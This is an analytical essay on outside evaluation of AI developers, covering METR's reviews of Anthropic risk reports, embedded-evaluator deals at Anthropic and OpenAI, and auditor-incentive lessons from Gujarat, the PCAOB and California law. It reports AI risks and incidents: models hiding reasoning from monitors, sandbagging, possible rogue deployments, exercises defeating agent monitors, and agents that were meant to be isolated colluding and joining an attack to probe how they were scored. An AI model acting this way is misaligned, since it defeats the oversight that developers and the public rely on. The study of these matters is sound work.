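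For GPT-6 Astra, a reviewer would first list the steps required by the version of the Preparedness Framework in force on 3 September 2026. She would then ask OpenAI for the dated Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the record of the leadership's decision. If the recommendation were dated after the launch, she would report a breach even if Astra had harmed nobody. She could do this months after the launch, but an earlier review would give OpenAI a chance to complete a missed step before launching.

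A review like this can show whether the published rule was in force, whether the developer took the promised steps, and where the records differ from the public account. The reviewer does not have to say whether the safeguards were good enough. Illinois's yearly audits will have the same limit, as does the outside review Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

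Two auditors may both report that a company complied, even though one read documents the company had picked and the other searched its records herself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. At the first level, an auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time. At the fourth, she checks continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive her. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

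They did not build the levels around the four claims in a release decision, but the two fit together roughly as follows.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | Which claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information | That the company has handed over everything important | Part of the fourth (the conclusion follows), and the others only where the company supplies records |
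| 2 | More internal information, about the company's practices as well as its systems | That the records are genuine and the staff candid | The first two (rule in force, steps taken), and part of the third (truthful and full reporting) |
| 3 | Enough to test much of the company's account independently | That nobody has organised an elaborate deception | The first two firmly, and most of the third |
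| 4 | Continuous evidence that is hard to fake | Little about the company's conduct | The first three |

The fourth claim stays uncertain even at the top level, since there may be no test that shows whether a model is safe.

### METR's review of Claude Opus 4

METR's early work for Anthropic was close to the first level, with some features of the second. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began reviewing the report on 20 August, three months after Anthropic had released Opus 4, and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October, too late to affect that release.

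Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also shared the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. Outsiders who rely on published documents rarely see that kind of evidence.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability and that the company had never seen the model deliberately underperform on a test. METR also asked for a general assurance that Anthropic had not kept back anything essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. A company that wants to conceal something will find it easier to leave it out of a report than to lie in answer to a direct question, especially if its employees can read the answer, as METR asked Anthropic to allow.

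One of Anthropic's first answers, that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, was probably wrong. This matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down, which makes monitoring less useful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR does not suggest that Anthropic had hidden this. METR's question seems to have led the company to evidence it had not looked for. By asking such questions, a reviewer can catch an honest mistake that they could not find in the company's own files.

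METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR managed only one interview before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak test. For example, if one in ten relevant employees would know that an answer was false and say so, one interview would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews would have about a 65% chance.

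METR could not check some of the evidence at all. Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage.

Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR looked at how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The removed passages were fairly small and covered technical matters such as training data filtering. METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that the public version marked all of them. This partly solves the problem of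 legitimate secrecy, because readers have an outside assessment of the omissions and don't have to accept or suspect them all.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might in theory pursue a harmful aim without spelling it out in its reasoning, so Anthropic's tests would miss it. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, a reason that will carry less weight with each stronger model. The final review lists three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, and METR considered none of them serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

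### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

The following spring, METR (2026) was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

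METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The fourth claim, that the conclusion follows from the evidence, therefore failed even though the conclusion was probably true. Someone who judged Anthropic only by the outcome would miss this failure, and Anthropic's reasoning might produce a false conclusion if applied to a more capable model.

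Anthropic prepared changes to the section, and METR published reviews of both versions, advising readers to start with the first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had also published reviews of two successive versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Readers who have both versions can see which faults the developer corrected only after an outsider pointed them out.

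A review may also be public only because the developer allowed it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic redact any passage or stop publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but less so about reviews under such terms in general, because outsiders may never hear of one that a developer has blocked. Suppose that six of ten reviews are favourable and four are critical. If developers block three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, of which six are favourable.

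Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but had no other internal records to compare it with.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR had much more information when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this threshold.

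METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its employees. Rodriguez reports METR's best estimate that, by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. The internal scores mattered because they covered unreleased models, and the speed-up is much harder to see in the public models alone.

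In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, saying that, on her reading, the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

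METR's figures don't quite prove this. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. That is just under the threshold if only AI's own contribution counts, and the range of estimates extends well above and below it. Still, METR would not have called a crossing plausible if it had found clear evidence that Anthropic was below the threshold.

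The private version of the risk report also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written internally. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version says that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

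The public sentence was not false, since it matches Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Readers of the public version could not have noticed the omission. This is the clearest example in what METR reported of an evaluator using inside access to test the third claim, that the developer reported its evidence truthfully and in full.

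METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but it couldn't show why the evidence led to those conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, and an outsider can't judge which side had the better argument.

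Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The concern about increasing risk is serious, but another evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything sensitive. Until one does, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is still an improvement on having to trust Anthropic's.

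### Testing and investigating on site

Inside access also lets outsiders produce evidence that the developer doesn't have. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Updates* records that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can learn more about whether a safeguard works from these exercises than from reading the developers' files, because the developers had not known about these weaknesses.

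Investigators who arrive after an incident have to work with whatever records exist. METR worked on site at OpenAI to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and published its findings on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

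Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks, so METR's investigators relied on AI agents to read the records. This makes a quick investigation possible, but an AI agent can overlook or misread a message, and nobody will notice the error unless a person checks the same message. Investigators could estimate how often the AI makes such errors by having people read a random sample, or by planting messages that it should flag.

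The investigation concentrated on one week in July. It did much to explain the agents' conduct, but it did not settle Senator Hawley's accusation that OpenAI had knowingly let the tests continue. Only a search of earlier staff messages could settle that.

Evaluators can also find serious problems without studying a company's records, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its simulated cyber exercises with GPT-6 Astra.

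### The terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to give outsiders more permanent inside access. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices.

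METR is the only evaluator with such broad rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

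ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements with four organisations that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles technical assistance more than an audit, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

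The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are known in most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees on an approved list; OpenAI must hear of substantive talks with others first | Interviews are not among the announced terms |
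| Internal messages | Internal tools comparable to those of risk assessment staff | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Use of what employees say | No attestation rule reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No attestation rule announced |
| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; no results on models used only internally |
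| Disputes | METR may challenge redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions or refused attestations limit its conclusions | Transluce may go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's encouragement to its staff. A rule that lets employees talk freely may be more useful to an evaluator than another database, because an evaluator can't ask for a record without knowing it exists.

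Apollo's attestation rule reasonably protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or a rumour published as fact. But it also lets OpenAI decide what happens to a true statement that no document supports. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI refused an attestation limits the damage. Readers would then know that something was missing, like the buyer in Milgrom's sales game, but they would not know what the employee had said, and OpenAI might have an innocent reason to refuse.

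Transluce has a similar right over access. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. For the first time, outsiders would have a partial list of what an evaluator wanted to see but didn't.

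### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and spoke of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack. She argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find their own blind spots.

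Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is the best evidence on this point, because Transluce accepted the terms and has no obvious reason to belittle them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier commitment, and he finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord. If they do, OpenAI has kept the weaker of two promises and could later treat it as the only one.

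OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. This is a fair defence of starting with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's, since Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier.

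Concerns about security and intellectual property are a better explanation. According to Reuters, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about leaks of trade secrets. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several rival developers would be an even more attractive target.

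Those concerns support vetting evaluators' staff, keeping the work on OpenAI's own devices and removing technical details from reports. They are a weaker reason to bar evaluators from talking freely to employees or reading selected messages on the company's premises, because a right to redact the report would still keep the secrets from being published. OpenAI could argue that six people who have read its internal messages will remember them, whatever the final report leaves out, but Anthropic accepted that risk with METR.

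Altman's pledge had no deadline, so it is too early to call it broken. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access that they have not yet defined. The terms of that access will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep the pledge.

### Does anyone inside check the release decision?

At the end of November 2026, the OpenAI pilots were too new to have produced findings. Transluce had not yet started, and Apollo's four months had barely begun. OpenAI describes the first assessments as focused on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

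Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A clear failure on any of them would be a strong reason to delay a release. But none concerns what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether it had the full evidence, or whether the leadership followed the framework. METR's and Transluce's tasks at OpenAI do not cover those questions either.

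METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Those tests give the people who decide on release more evidence, but they do not show how those people used it.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer, because METR is allowed to report on the company's practices as well as its risks. With access similar to that of the risk assessment teams, METR could probably follow a release from the first test to the final approval. METR can choose whether to do this, but its reviews so far have examined Anthropic's arguments about danger rather than whether the company followed procedure.

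At OpenAI, an outside evaluator can influence a release decision most directly through the board. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will therefore have a source of information besides management. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish those results, but the committee will receive them. If the model is a candidate for release, the directors could learn of a problem from Transluce in time to act. The public would not learn of the problem from Transluce's report and would have to judge from the committee's decision, if OpenAI disclosed that decision.

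## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose the four organisations in its November pilots. The public relies on these evaluators to find out what a developer has not told it, so the public is the principal and the evaluator is its agent. But the public did not hire the evaluators and cannot replace them. This adds a second delegation problem to the first, because outsiders who can't see whether the developer tested its model honestly usually can't see how thoroughly the evaluator checked either.

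### Three ways to depend on a developer

An evaluator may depend on the developer for access, income and future work, or for only some of these. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but Google gave it access to Gemini 2.5 only after the release. A commercial auditor's contract may guarantee its fee and access, but the auditor may still judge a client leniently because it hopes to be hired again the next year.

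METR depends on developers mainly for access, and its money comes largely from philanthropy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and in August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free computing credits. Donors can have views or investments of their own, but a developer can't cut off their donations.

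A developer can still deny METR access, or set terms that make its work nearly useless to the public. METR has written that nobody should think of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. OpenAI also did not let the testers retrain GPT-4 for particular tasks or test the final version.

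An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR used internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. An evaluator that only wanted to please the companies would not have written that. Anthropic gave METR broader access a few months later, so the criticism has not obviously harmed their relationship. But in its sabotage and automation reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of the relationship.

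OpenAI selected both Apollo Research and Transluce and will decide whether to invite them back, so they may not be fully independent of it, even though Apollo started in 2023 on philanthropic grants and Transluce is a nonprofit. Readers weighing their findings would want to know whether OpenAI pays for the pilots, how much of each group's income any payments make up, and whether any of the assessors own OpenAI shares.

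### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factories in western India provide the best evidence on what happens when auditors depend on the companies they check. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most of these plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. Under the rules, which looked strict, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

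Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
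2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit. Under the old rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the required sampling cost at most plants. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
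4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

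The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

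About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

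Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers introduced it at the same time for every plant under the new rules. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The regulator was slow to act on the results. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but put them into force only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also dates the reform to 2015.

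### Which parts would work for AI?

The central fund is the easiest part to copy. If a thorough outside review cost $5 million and 20 releases a year needed one (both numbers are invented), the fund would need $100 million a year, or 0.25% of the $40 billion OpenAI alone was reportedly earning in August 2026. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would react to paying a levy.

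Random assignment removes the reward for leniency. If a developer can choose among five evaluators, the most lenient may get all the work, whereas a lottery gives each a fifth of it however strict they are. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms participated in the first year and 34 in the second, and they all took the same kinds of sample. AI evaluators, by contrast, are few and specialised. A lottery among all of them might assign SecureBio's biologists to test for deception, and one limited to evaluators who specialise in deception might have only two or three candidates. A public body could choose the evaluator instead, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

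Either kind of assignment does little unless the developer has to give the evaluator access. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or disconnect its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. No US law gives an outside evaluator a comparable right to test an unreleased AI model.

Re-checks would work well for some claims in a release decision and badly for others. A second reviewer can read the same dated records and see whether the first missed a late approval or an unreported test. She can also rerun a test, but she would need almost the same version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and the model may answer differently each time. The engineers in Gujarat had an agreed way to measure particles in a chimney, but nobody has an agreed way to measure whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize"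 severe harm. If two evaluators disagree about that, the second isn't necessarily right.

This makes accuracy bonuses risky in AI evaluation. An evaluator whose pay depended on matching a second opinion would learn to predict that opinion, and an unusual but correct warning would cost her money. It would be safer to pay for work that can be scored, such as finding planted faults.

The experiment also depended on a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. An AI developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million has less reason to change its behaviour when reports about it become more accurate.

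### What changed after Enron?

Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest for longer. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the profession's self-regulation with oversight by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

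The board decides which firms may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine those firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing a selection of their audits. A levy on public companies pays for most of this work. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years.

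Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues noted that three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but that Congress had not adopted the idea. The researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Research on the board is mostly favourable. Because some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, the board could inspect only some of the foreign auditors of US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares those auditors with the rest. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and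 Maffett, 2020) finds that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the board's regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. These measures are indirect, because nobody went back to establish what the true accounts were, whereas engineers in Gujarat did go back to check.

Two decades of inspection have not made audits reliably thorough. The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong.

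Inspectors can develop conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the board who brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspectors came, and paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. Gujarat's engineers came unannounced, but surprise visits don't work if someone leaks the schedule.

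### California's two new laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a quality mark for them and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, but neither changes who chooses or pays the auditor.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Such an organisation may take payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but no part of the fee may depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the organisation is free of the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that has conflicts of interest, misrepresents its work or fails to meet appropriate standards. Each organisation must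 report yearly to the agency and the legislature, including on funding changes relevant to its independence.

The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and one that wants an easier review can go elsewhere. The main legal incentive is that an audit that met the standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sues over harm from a model.

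An early version of the bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, a developer with a certified model would have been presumed, at the start of any lawsuit over injury or property damage, to have taken reasonable care. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and dropping the presumption weakened both incentives.

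AB 1405 is stricter. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count, but a METR review of how dangerous a model is might not.

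Under AB 1405, an auditor can't review work it designed, or take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The audit fee alone doesn't count as such an interest. A former OpenAI employee who had kept her shares would probably have to stay off an audit of OpenAI. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

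The auditor must say what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access, which would let a reader tell a thorough review from a thin one. But the report goes to the developer, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

Enforcement depends on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and the auditor must not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The act does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. This "fire alarm" oversight works poorly if a lenient audit suits both the auditor and the developer, since the people who know about it have little reason to complain. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported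 an estimate that running an earlier version of the register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Legislators also removed a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final text forbids an individual to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the developer days later. The KPMG case suggests that the dropped rule addressed a real danger, although it might also have made good auditors harder for developers to find, because it limited where auditors could work next.

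### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | In California's new laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | The developer can't pay extra for a clean report | It can hire someone else next time | Yes, for organisations designated under SB 813 |
| Pooled fees | The evaluator's income no longer comes from the developer it is checking | The developer may still choose the evaluator and control access | No |
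| Assignment by lottery or by a public body | Leniency no longer wins work | The developer can still give poor access | No |
| Re-checks by a body that audits auditors | Careless or biased work is more likely to come to light | Disagreements about what counts as safe | Only investigations after a complaint |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators are less influenced by past or future jobs | The few qualified people become scarcer | 12 months after leaving the developer; none before joining it |

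The rules California adopted resemble those Gujarat already had on paper when 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Certification, the threat of removal and limits on repeat work did not overcome the pressure on auditors from plants that could take their business elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that a register will do much by itself. One important difference is that METR and Transluce publish their work under their own names and depend on a reputation for rigour, while few people outside the regulator would have read a Gujarat plant's audit. A commercial market for yearly compliance audits, such as those Illinois will require, may look more like Gujarat's.

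### The developers' case for choosing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends leaving the choice to developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to be useful. It adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that no technical standards exist for testing the most dangerous abilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. Repeating all of a developer's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets.

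Competence is a serious concern because an evaluator who can't get a model to perform at its best will underestimate it, and a developer knows better than a state agency which evaluators can do this. Security is also a serious concern, as the attacks that METR (2026) disclosed show. Speed matters because an evaluator who has never used the developer's systems and arrives a week before a launch may spend that week setting up.

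But these reasons only justify requiring evaluators to meet certain standards, not letting the developer choose among those who qualify. A public body could keep a list of evaluators who have passed tests of skill and security, which developers would help write. It could then assign an evaluator from the list and let the developer object for a stated reason, such as the evaluator's work for a rival. Assigning an evaluator for two years, rather than for one release, would give them time to learn the developer's systems before a model is ready. They might also grow friendly with the staff in that time, a risk that Sarbanes-Oxley addresses in auditing by requiring audit partners to rotate off a client.

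The strength of the developers' case also depends on the evaluator's purpose. The forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work, those that test its claims by other methods, and those that supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. A company that needs extra biologists should choose them itself, but it has a much weaker claim to choose the person who tells the public whether its work was sound.

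The scarcity of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer, because a list of two evaluators hardly restricts the developer. The shortage may ease if laws create steady demand and pooled fees make the work profitable, but that would take years. Until then, a developer could voluntarily pay into an independent fund and let the fund's managers choose who evaluates its next release. The developer would still control access, but an evaluator would no longer need that developer's goodwill to get the next job.

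## Can employees supply the information that outsiders lack?

Outside evaluators, whoever pays them, have to ask the developer for records and trust that they are complete. But the engineer who ran a test knows whether it was stopped early, and the colleague who summarised the results knows what was left out. An employee who was there is usually the best source on whether the developer took a promised step. Staff are a weaker source on whether a model is safe, since they may disagree about that themselves.

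### Why people who know stay silent

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested shares and his freedom to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. Outsiders know about Kokotajlo because he refused, and they would not know about someone who signed such an agreement and kept to it.

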